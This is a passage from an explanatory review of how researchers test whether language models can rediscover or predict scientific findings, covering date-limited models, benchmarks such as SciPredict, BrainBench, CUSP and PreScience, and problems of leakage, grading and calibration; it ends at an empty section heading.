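The best-known proposal for a date-limited model comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, reports that Hassabis described the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Luo and colleagues credit it to a 2025 interview with him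 in *TIME*.

David Benrimoh and colleagues proposed a version in which an AI system must rediscover a known breakthrough and can request experiments that were possible at the time. This is closer to how scientists work, but it adds another route for leaks. Whoever supplies the results knows which experiments turned out to matter, and could help the system by answering some requests more fully than others. Fixing a set of period measurements before the test begins would reduce this risk.

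The cutoff date also determines how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. Training text up to 1911 would include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could perhaps derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but can't form such assumptions themselves, because there was too little data to suggest them. The 1907 idea is one of the most important of these assumptions, so a test of Zahavy's claim would need a cutoff before 1907.

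Language is another obstacle. Einstein published these papers in German, and both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text. If either failed to reach general relativity, one reason could be that its training data lacked the work the theory builds on.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, attempted an earlier version of the test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it on physics texts and, according to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain.

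One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. 张 reports that the model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's proposal. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model failed in most cases, and it often imitated the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the ideas.

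The answer about pulses is weaker evidence of inference than it seems. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, and in the late 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses. The model may have been repeating an old idea. What was new in Einstein's proposal was that the energy of each packet depends on the frequency of the light:

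E = hν

Here h is a constant that Max Planck introduced in 1900 and ν is the light's frequency. An evaluator could decide in advance that an answer counts only if it includes either this relation or the prediction that electrons leave the metal with more energy when the frequency rises.

The later model *GPT-1905* would make a good comparison. According to its model card, its training text includes Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon, the modern name for Einstein's packet of light. If it did better than GPT-1900 on the same questions, the extra findings might have helped it reason further. The comparison would be fair only if both models received the same post-training.

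Partial success is also hard to grade because a model can make good predictions without finding a general law. 张 describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

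### Modern knowledge in prompts and grading

Evaluators can give a model later knowledge in the prompt, even if its training text contains none. Hla's lift example clearly does this, since finding the right thought experiment was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Even a neutral question about the photoelectric effect reveals that the effect matters more than the hundreds of other puzzles physicists faced in 1900. A fairer prompt would include many unexplained observations from the period and let the model choose among them.

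Post-training is harder to keep free of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after post-training.

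A model could learn physics by the same mechanism. If a modern judge rates answers higher when they sound like quantum theory, each round of training moves the model towards that theory, even though no document in its training data mentions it. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers written freely by a modern language model. Those answers are another possible source of GPT-1900's remark about pulses.

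For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed an answer in the training set only if its words came from a particular pre-1913 passage, apart from common words such as "the". Modern models still helped to write some of the questions and select the question-answer pairs. An AI judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time and GPT-1900's the rest. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the restriction may have made its answers worse, although a modern judge may also have favoured GPT-1900's more modern style.

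### What a failure can show

Date-limited models would have to be much larger to test whether AI can make major discoveries. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that a very large one could rediscover relativity, but expect a model with 3 billion parameters to fail 99% of the time even if the large one could succeed. Seeing the small model fail should then lower their estimate only to 49.7%. Hla's results are therefore almost no evidence for Zahavy's view that language models are incapable of such discoveries. A success would be much stronger evidence against that view, once evaluators had ruled out leaks.

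Larger models need more text than some periods can provide. Hla trained *GPT-1964* on books only up to 1922 and on newspapers for the rest of its period. According to its model card, it is "mostly useless" because it just writes like a newspaper. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release an intermediate model in summer 2026, but Liu's overview of the field, which cites web pages checked that October, lists only the April version of talkie.

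Recent cutoffs leave much more text to train on and avoid most of the scanning errors in older text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models for financial research with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, trained on roughly 100 billion tokens per year. The largest has 4 billion parameters, so cost still limits their size.

Until larger models exist, evaluators can use a modern twin to check whether a question is too hard for a model of a given size. If talkie's twin can't explain the photoelectric effect after reading about it on the web, there is little point in asking talkie to discover the explanation. If the twin can explain it and talkie can't, a model of that size can at least state the answer, although discovering it may take far more ability. Today's small models are better suited to tests of smaller steps, where the training text contains the earlier findings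 and the missing conclusion is simple enough for the twin to state.

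## Predicting the results of experiments

The result of a single experiment is about the right size of conclusion to withhold from a model. The background and method exist before anyone knows the result, so an evaluator can give a model both and ask what the researchers found. This also works for large commercial models, as long as the paper first appeared after their training ended. Most of the difficulty is in writing a question that doesn't give away the answer.

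### Turning a paper into a question

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. One comes from *Social Tolerance and Innovation in Capuchins*, a September 2025 preprint comparing 23 white-faced capuchin monkeys with 20 brown capuchins. The researchers measured social tolerance by scattering apple pieces over a small area and recording what share of the group fed there together. They measured problem-solving with three puzzle boxes containing food.

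An evaluator can turn such a paper into a question in five steps:

1. Date the paper by its first public version. SciPredict excludes any paper whose first version was online by 31 March 2025.
2. Describe the set-up and the measurements without the results.
3. Add background that was public before the study.
4. Remove anything written with the result in mind. The subtitle of the capuchin preprint states that the more tolerant brown capuchins are better problem-solvers, so the model must not see it.
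5. Write wrong answers that fit the background and are as detailed as the right one.

The last step is the hardest. The capuchin question has four options: white-faced capuchins equal brown capuchins in both social tolerance and puzzle performance, are higher on both, are lower on both, or are more tolerant but worse at the puzzles. The question's background mentions that brown capuchins show "notable social tolerance" when foraging. Only the third option, which is correct, makes white-faced capuchins less tolerant, so a model can pick it without predicting anything about the puzzles. A better version would make them less tolerant in every option and vary only their performance on the puzzles.

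Two rounds of expert review didn't catch this. A quick extra check is to show a model the background and the answer options without the experiment. If the model still does well, the question doesn't test whether it can work out what that experiment would find.

Questions that ask for a number don't need a set of wrong options, but someone has to decide which answers are close enough. For the drift of one optical device, SciPredict accepts 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. For the response time of a light-driven electrode, it accepts 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the highest acceptable answer is 21 times the lowest.

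### Real and altered abstracts

An earlier benchmark, BrainBench, uses paper abstracts as questions. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists altered each one so that it reported a substantially different result but still read coherently. The test-taker sees both versions and must choose the original.

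People read the two versions and chose one. For the models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in the abstract, a small difference can mean a clear preference. For example, if two 250-token versions had perplexities of 8.0 and 8.1, the model would give the first (8.1/8.0)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 times the probability of the second.

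The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from experts whose self-rated expertise on that question was in the top 20% raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, did about as well as larger ones.

The models might have picked up on clumsy wording in the altered passages. To test this, Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences that differed, and accuracy fell sharply. The models were therefore using the rest of the abstract, including the methods. But the researchers who ran each study wrote it after they knew the result, and they may have chosen background that leads up to that result. A question built from the study's plan would avoid this problem.

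Models and people also found different questions hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and experts. The models may combine evidence that people overlook, or they may respond to patterns of wording that people ignore. The same uncertainty applies to experiments with models trained on reversed text.

### The compression check for memorization

The abstracts could also have been in the training data. To look for signs of this, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. Repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. If the model predicts a text well even though zlib can't compress it much, the model may have memorized it. The Gettysburg Address, which probably occurs many times in any large training collection,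 showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

This is weak evidence that the models hadn't been trained on the abstracts. For the models whose training data the researchers knew, the ratios for texts inside and outside that data overlapped heavily. The researchers suggest that models store scientific articles, which seldom appear more than once in training data, as general patterns. But a model could also learn a paper's result from one copy without memorizing the wording, and the check would miss that.

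The researchers also found that models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. If preprints of the early papers had leaked, the models might have done better on those. But with 200 questions, a comparison between the two halves of the year has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a moderate leak.

### Lower scores on SciPredict

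SciPredict is much harder. About 40% of its questions are multiple-choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number. Writing and checking the questions took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. The models had no web access. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

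Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 15 models, at 25.3% without background. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23.1%, GPT-5.2 scored 20.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B came last at 14.7%. The experts scored 20.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 5-point lead over them is within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for 405 questions. A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and failed all the rest would get about 10%. The other models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen 3 models and DeepSeek-V3.

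Background written by experts raised the models' scores by about 3 points on average, even though each model already knew more than 70% of the facts in it. When Sehwag and colleagues left out the facts a model knew, most models did worse than with the full background. Background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered their scores. A model can evidently know an earlier finding but fail to use it. An evaluator who wants to test inference should therefore put the earlier findings in the prompt, not just check that the model knows them.

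The date limit may have been too early for the newest models. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in November and December 2025, so their developers could have trained them on papers from that spring. The low scores suggest that any such leak helped little.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

Forecasters are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 70% of the predictions they make with 70% confidence come true. A laboratory could use a model that is right only a quarter of the time if the model's confidence distinguished its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

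Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings predicted the models' successes better than the models' own ratings did. The experts can have given the top rating to at most a quarter of the questions, since 80% accuracy on more than that would have put their overall score above 20%.

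One expert's answer helps explain the difference. The question was about a ratio that describes fluctuations in the number of protons produced when gold nuclei collide. The expert knew that an earlier run of the same detector had found a value of about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. The expert's rating was well calibrated because they recognized that someone had already made nearly the same measurement. They also cited a specific figure in the earlier paper, which suggests that some experts consulted the literature, an option the models did not have.

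On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the two perplexities were further apart. This is weaker than calibration, because the gap ranks predictions by reliability but doesn't measure how reliable each one is. The gap is also computed from the models' internal probabilities, whereas SciPredict relies on the models' self-reports.

### Four kinds of question in CUSP

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test called CUSP. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, with the rest from popular AI papers and leaderboards. The researchers dated each journal paper by the earliest record in several databases, including preprint servers. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, leaving out newly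 coined names that might give the answer away. Grok 3 then rejected questions that were vague or didn't match the abstract, which left 17,429.

One paper, about drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine, illustrates the types. It found that drugs favouring the release of GTP, a signalling molecule, over its binding could strengthen pain relief without worsening side effects.

| Type | Question | GPT-5.4's answer | Correct answer |
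|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, real claim | Will a method show this by December 2025? | No | Yes |
| Yes or no, altered claim | Will a method show a preference for GTP release without stronger or longer pain relief? | Yes | No |
| Mechanism, four options | Which approach is most likely to separate pain relief from side effects? | Weaker downstream signalling | Favouring GTP release |
| Date | When will it happen? | November 2029 | December 2025 |
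| Free response | Propose a method | A system that models the receptor and designs new drugs | Graded from 0 to 10 |

The score for a date is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 was off by 47 months and scored 0.009. The next table shows each model's results on advances after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Yes or no | Mechanism | Free response | Date score |
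|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 0.178 |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 0.500 |

GPT-5.4 chose the correct mechanism far more often than the 25% expected by chance. On the yes-or-no questions, every model scored below the 57.03% it would have gotten by always answering no.

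Wu and colleagues also measured calibration. They grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. GPT-5.4 was 85% confident on average and 82% accurate on questions about mechanisms, with an ECE of 0.03. On yes-or-no questions it was 70% confident and 50% accurate, with an ECE of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 was 91% confident and 59% accurate on questions about mechanisms. Calibration therefore depends on the type of question as well as the model.

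The predicted dates are less informative. Every model tended to predict advances later than they happened, but CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster who spread predictions over the next five years would look too pessimistic on this test, because it leaves out the slower advances. The researchers also asked questions about the future, which provide a fairer example. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. A model reached that score in May, earlier than all six models had predicted.

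### What search added

For 500 of the advances, Wu and colleagues compared no search, search limited to material from before the cutoff, and unrestricted search. The table covers only advances after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Question | No search | Limited search | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (123 advances) | Yes or no | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| | Mechanism | 82% | 77% | 92% |
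| | Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (286) | Yes or no | 57% | 58% | 67% |
| | Mechanism | 72% | 70% | 81% |
| | Date score | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (381) | Yes or no | 48% | 49% | 58% |
| | Mechanism | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| | Date score | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Limited search clearly helped only DeepSeek-R1, and only with mechanisms and dates. Limited search helped much more with advances from before the cutoff, raising GPT-5.4's date score from 0.28 to 0.72, almost as high as the 0.75 with unrestricted search. This is probably because the search stopped at the model's own cutoff, so it could return the papers the questions were about.

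The difference in performance between limited and unrestricted search, which Wu and colleagues call a forecasting gap, doesn't measure how much better a forecaster could have done. Unrestricted search lets the model look up the answer. Even a perfect forecaster would do worse without it, since nobody can work out the exact month in which a journal will publish a paper.

### Whether the yes-or-no questions measure foresight

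The 57.03% figure is just the share of claims that were altered (3,656 of 6,411). No forecaster could have known that share, so scoring below it means little by itself. A more informative result is that the models barely distinguished real claims from altered ones. Over the whole set, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the real claims and 60.3% of the altered ones. The rates were 93.2% and 90.8% for Llama 3.3, and 19.0% and 23.4% for GPT-4o.

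This could mean that the models are bad at predicting results, but some of the alterations are too small for anyone to catch by prediction. One paper reported a thin film that reduced electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at one thickness and 80 at another. The altered claim changed these to 75 and 85, and nobody could have known beforehand which pair the experiment would produce.

Other altered claims may be true. A paper on metal catalysts concluded that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the supporting oxide. The altered version added "for particle sizes below 2 nm", and the correct answer became "no", which means only that the abstract doesn't support the altered claim. The claim may well be true, because the abstract states that the theory covers nanoparticles and even single atoms.

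The results with search strengthen these doubts. If the answers were on record, a model that could search for them should get most of them right. Over all 500 advances, unrestricted search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 49.9% to 59.9%, although its accuracy on questions about mechanisms reached 95.6%. For advances after its cutoff, its Brier score with unrestricted search was 0.016 on real claims and 0.518 on altered ones, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model apparently found the right paper and then accepted altered versions of the paper's findings. Some of these errors come from careless reading and others may come from faulty labels, but neither has much to do with prediction.

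The best evidence in favour of the questions is a comparison on 100 AI advances. Given the same evidence, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. However, the people took part after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but people who follow AI could still have vaguely remembered what had succeeded.

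Asking which of two versions is more likely, as BrainBench does, would at least cancel out a model's general tendency to say yes or no. The alterations would also have to be large enough for earlier evidence to favour one version.

### Claims about materials

Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) also tested models on single claims in *MATTER-OF-FACT*, but took more care over the false ones. They had a language model write pairs of true and false claims based on 500 papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. They told it to make the false claims infeasible, not merely unsupported, and to avoid giveaways such as the word "not". The benchmark has about 8,400 claims, half of them true. The test claims come from papers posted between January 2024 and April 2025.

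Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 72%, after seeing 20 solved examples. It was right on 78% of qualitative claims and 63% of quantitative ones. The best scores for o4-mini and GPT-4o mini were 71% and 68%. Letting the models search papers published before the source paper made little difference. When Jansen and colleagues removed the date limit, o4-mini reached 90% and Claude 87%. Given the source paper itself, they reached 96% and 100%. The labels are therefore much easier to confirm than those of CUSP's yes-or-no questions.

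A score of around 70% may still overstate how well the models predict. The twenty solved examples raised o4-mini's score from 58% to 71%. So few examples can't teach a model much materials science, so it may partly have learned what this benchmark's false claims look like. O4-mini could also have been trained on some of the test papers, because the date limit applied only to search and the model's reported cutoff is June 2024. GPT-4o mini's score of 68% is better evidence of prediction because that model's reported cutoff is earlier, in October 2023.

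### Recognizing a result and producing one

The last column adjusts the scores for guessing, which makes them easier to compare. It gives each score's improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement, (score − guess) / (100 − guess).

| Test | What the model does | Score | Guessing | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSP mechanisms, GPT-5.4 | Chooses from four options | 79.2% | 25% | 72% |
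| BrainBench, average model | Chooses from two abstracts | 81.4% | 50% | 63% |
| Matter-of-Fact, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judges one claim | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| SciPredict, Gemini 3 Pro | Chooses, writes or gives a number | 25.3% | About 10% | 17% |
| CUSP yes or no, GPT-5.4 | Judges one claim | 49.1% | 50% | −2% |

Models predict results best when they can choose from a list that includes the true one. They then only have to rate the true result as more likely than the other options, rather than more likely than everything else they might write. Suppose a model gives the true result a probability of 10%, a mistaken idea 30%, and three other outcomes 5% or less each. It will give the mistaken idea if it has to write an answer, but it will choose the true result if the only alternatives are the three unlikely outcomes. Adding the mistaken idea to the options would make it wrong again, so a multiple-choice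 score depends heavily on which alternatives the question's writer chose.

When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from SciPredict's multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers about the same experiments, accuracy fell for nearly every model. Results on CUSP's free-response questions fit the same pattern. GPT-5.4's proposals scored 6.2 out of 10 for technical detail but only 3.3 for matching the method that worked. A language model graded the proposals, and its overall scores had a correlation of just 0.34 with people's on 60 answers, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the exact figures.

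An evaluator looking for evidence of inference should first ask for a written prediction, then show the answer options in a separate session. A model that succeeds only with the options may be useful for judging which results are plausible, but it hasn't predicted the result by itself.

Newer models have superseded every model in these four studies, from Llama 2 on BrainBench to GPT-5.4 on CUSP, so the scores don't measure what current AI can predict. Running current models on the same questions wouldn't measure this reliably either, because their training data may include the papers. SciPredict would need questions from newer papers, while CUSP's developers keep adding recent advances.

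## Predicting later papers and methods

A model asked to predict an experiment's result is given the design. Predicting what researchers will study next, or which method they will invent, is harder because the model has only the earlier literature to work from. To grade these predictions against later papers, evaluators must first decide what counts as a match.

### Mining the literature up to a given year

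This kind of prediction is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson therefore proposed that fish oil might relieve the syndrome. In 1989 a trial with 32 patients found that it delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the syndrome, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

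Swanson's discovery is a very clear case of inference, because the evidence was public but no paper had stated the conclusion. Later researchers used it to test software by giving programs medical papers from before Swanson's article and checking whether they reached his conclusion about fish oil. But the programmers know the answer and can adjust their software until it appears. A single success also doesn't show how often the software is right, since a program that links papers through shared terms can produce thousands of false leads.

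In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did measure a hit rate, for materials that turn heat into electricity (thermoelectrics). They trained an algorithm called Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. It gives each word a list of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

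where a is the list for the material and b is the list for the word "thermoelectric". A material can rank highly even if no abstract mentions it together with that word, as long as both occur near the same other words.

To test the ranking on the past, the researchers trained separate versions on abstracts up to successive years from 2001 onwards. For each version, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. But many random materials are obviously unsuitable, and the top 50 were only three times as likely to be studied as random materials with a band gap, an electronic property that good thermoelectrics usually need.

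Each version was in effect a small model limited to text from before a certain date, so later text is unlikely to explain the result. However, the test counted a material as a success if researchers studied it, whether or not it worked well. Separate physical calculations suggested that the top ten materials from the full collection would, on average, do better than known thermoelectrics on one important measure.

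### Writing the abstract of a future paper

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for language models from 97,820 AI papers posted on arXiv. The 44,984 papers from October 2023 to September 2024 are for training models, and the 52,836 from October 2024 to September 2025 are for testing them. In the main task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of a test paper's influential references, the earlier papers most central to its contribution. The model then writes the test paper's title and abstract. The median test paper has two influential references.

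GPT-5 grades the result against the real abstract on a scale from 1 to 10 called LACER. To show GPT-5 what the scores mean, the researchers gave it five series of examples. In each series, a typical influential reference has a score of 1 and a paraphrase of the real abstract has a score of 10. GPT-5 wrote the versions in between by changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the model design. LACER's rankings agreed with human rankings nearly as well as the human rankings agreed with each other, although the human raters were PreScience's developers.

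| Text compared with the real abstract | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Claude Opus 4.5 (1,000 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the same arXiv category | 1.27 | – |
| Written by OLMo 3 7B after training on the first year | 4.03 | – |
| Random influential reference | 4.31 | 4.05 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.71 | 4.53 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.55 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 5.64 | 4.65 |
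| Written by GPT-5 with search of earlier papers | 5.86 | – |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 9.79 |

For the version with search, software removed the target paper, everything dated the same day or later, and any paper with the same title or a long stretch of identical text. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may have been trained on some of the test papers, but they didn't score higher than GPT-5, and Ajith and colleagues found that such overlap made little difference.

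### What the references give away

Copying out one of the references already scores 4.31 out of 10, so GPT-5's score of 5.64 covers only (5.64 − 4.31) / (10 − 4.31) ≈ 23% of the distance between a copied reference and a perfect answer. With Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, the share falls to about 10%. The small model trained on the first year's papers scored lower than a copied reference.

The judge also doesn't use the scale as its designers intended. In the scale's examples, a typical reference has a score of 1, but the judge gives real references 4.31 on average. Differences between scores are therefore more meaningful than the scores themselves.

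References also help because together they can suggest the new idea. One test paper from September 2025 finds a direction in a model's internal activity and uses it to detect questions the model can't answer. Its references include a paper on unanswerable questions and hidden states, and another on how models represent true and false statements along straight lines. Given these and four others, GPT-5 with search proposed "Answerability Directions" and scored 9. Given the same references, GPT-4o proposed a general framework for questions with false assumptions and scored 4.

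GPT-5's answer was a reasonable inference from the references, but the paper's authors had chosen those references from a vast literature, knowing how they had used them. Another PreScience task tests only the ability to predict that choice. Given only a future paper's authors, a system ranks hundreds of thousands of earlier papers by how likely they are to be its influential references. If a paper has three such references, the best systems' top three guesses include about 0.2 of them on average. The main task therefore supplies most of what a forecaster would have to work out.

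Giving a model the real paper's references is acceptable in a test of inference, because the model should have the earlier findings, provided that the evaluator also reports the score for a copied reference. It is misleading in a test of whether a model can predict where a field is going. When Ajith and colleagues had software choose the authors and references too, and simulated a whole year of papers, the simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from that year.

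### Crediting an idea that any later paper matches

IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark of research directions by Li and colleagues, provides no reference list. A model receives the papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics up to a cutoff and proposes five ideas. With twelve monthly cutoffs, this makes 624 rounds. The later papers come from roughly the next four months and number 313 per round on average. The grading has three steps:

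1. Software finds the ten later papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea.
2. A language model scores each paper from 0 to 3 on whether it addresses the same problem, whether it uses the same method, and how specifically it carries out the core of the idea.
3. A paper matches if the scores for problem and method add up to at least 5 and the score for specificity is at least 2. Each paper can count for only one idea.

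The judge's distinctions can be fine. One idea was to automate the search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by planning tactics over several turns. For this idea, the judge accepted a paper whose system chose among seven known attacks but rejected one whose system discovered its own strategies.

The next table shows results for the best prompting strategy, in which the model summarizes recent papers and then proposes ideas from the summary. Another model rated the breadth of the ideas from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers.

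| Model | Rounds with at least one match | Ideas matched | Breadth of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 29.7% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 52.8% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2% | 17.2% | Not rated |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, so it would be surprising if it were better than GPT-4.1 at predicting the future of machine learning. Its ideas were much broader, and broad ideas match more papers. Across all the rated ideas, the share with a match rose from 20.5% for the narrowest group to 40.6% for the broadest. Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen's lead comes from breadth. Most of the lead remained when they required the top score for specificity, but breadth could still be the cause, because a paper can fully carry out a vague idea.

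### How many matches luck can produce

Suppose a forecaster has no foresight, and the judge wrongly accepts 3% of the papers it compares with an idea. The judge compares each idea with ten papers, so the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. With five ideas, there are 50 comparisons, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%. GPT-4.1's actual figures were 30% and 76%.

The 3% error rate is hypothetical, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 was merely lucky. Real errors would probably cluster on a few vague ideas, which would lower both figures. Nobody has measured the true error rate for these results. In an earlier version of the study, eight people judged 340 pairs of ideas and papers and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement).

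An evaluator can estimate the effect of luck by running the same matching on an equal number of papers from just before the cutoff. Any matches with those papers come from loose matching or ideas already in circulation, not foresight. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Forecaster | Ideas matched by later papers | Ideas matched by earlier papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 8 |
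| Specific | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 16 |

The broad forecaster has three times as many matches, but the specific one has twice as many beyond what the earlier papers would explain.

A simpler baseline is to submit recent papers as predictions. Fields change slowly, so some would match later work. Li and colleagues compared 21 systems, but all of them used a language model to write the ideas, so the results don't show how well copying recent papers would have done.

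### Good solutions that match nothing

The opposite error is to mark a good idea wrong because nobody published it. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this error in *AInstein* by grading solutions in two ways. They had a language model turn the abstract of each of 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, into a problem statement that left out the solution. A second model proposed a solution from memory, without searching, and revised it in response to criticism from itself and another model.

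A language model then scored each solution from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for whether it would solve the problem. A solution counted as a success if it scored at least 4 on both, and as a rediscovery if it also matched the published approach. When gpt-oss-120b proposed the solutions, 70–74% succeeded, but only 17–19% were rediscoveries. Using a different judge raised the best success rate to 84% but barely changed the rediscovery rate. On CUSP's free-response questions, GPT-5.4's proposals similarly scored higher for technical detail than for matching the method that worked.

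Nobody ran any of the solutions, so "succeeded" is a generous word here. Twenty experts also compared models' solutions with published ones for newer problems. Excluding ties, they judged the model's solution more likely to solve the problem 73.5% of the time. But they agreed only weakly with one another, and a convincing proposal can still fail when tried, whereas the published methods had at least been tested in experiments.

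Mishra and colleagues conclude from the high success rate and low rediscovery rate that the models were solving problems instead of recalling answers. The low rediscovery rate suggests that the models weren't reciting the ICLR papers, but they could have been recalling other papers. In one case, the problem was to make a type of neural network's confidence estimates more accurate, and the published solution used ideas from models of the brain. Two models independently proposed standard probabilistic methods instead, which may well work but were already in the literature.

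Rediscoveries are ambiguous too. For a memory system that stores hierarchical data, both models proposed moving an existing design into hyperbolic space, as the published paper did. Researchers had long used hyperbolic space for hierarchies, so the models could have inferred the idea from the problem statement. They could also have been trained on the paper, because gpt-oss-120b's reported cutoff is June 2024 and some of the papers may have been online by then. Comparing rediscovery rates for papers first posted before and after that date would help distinguish inference from memory.

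### Rules for matching

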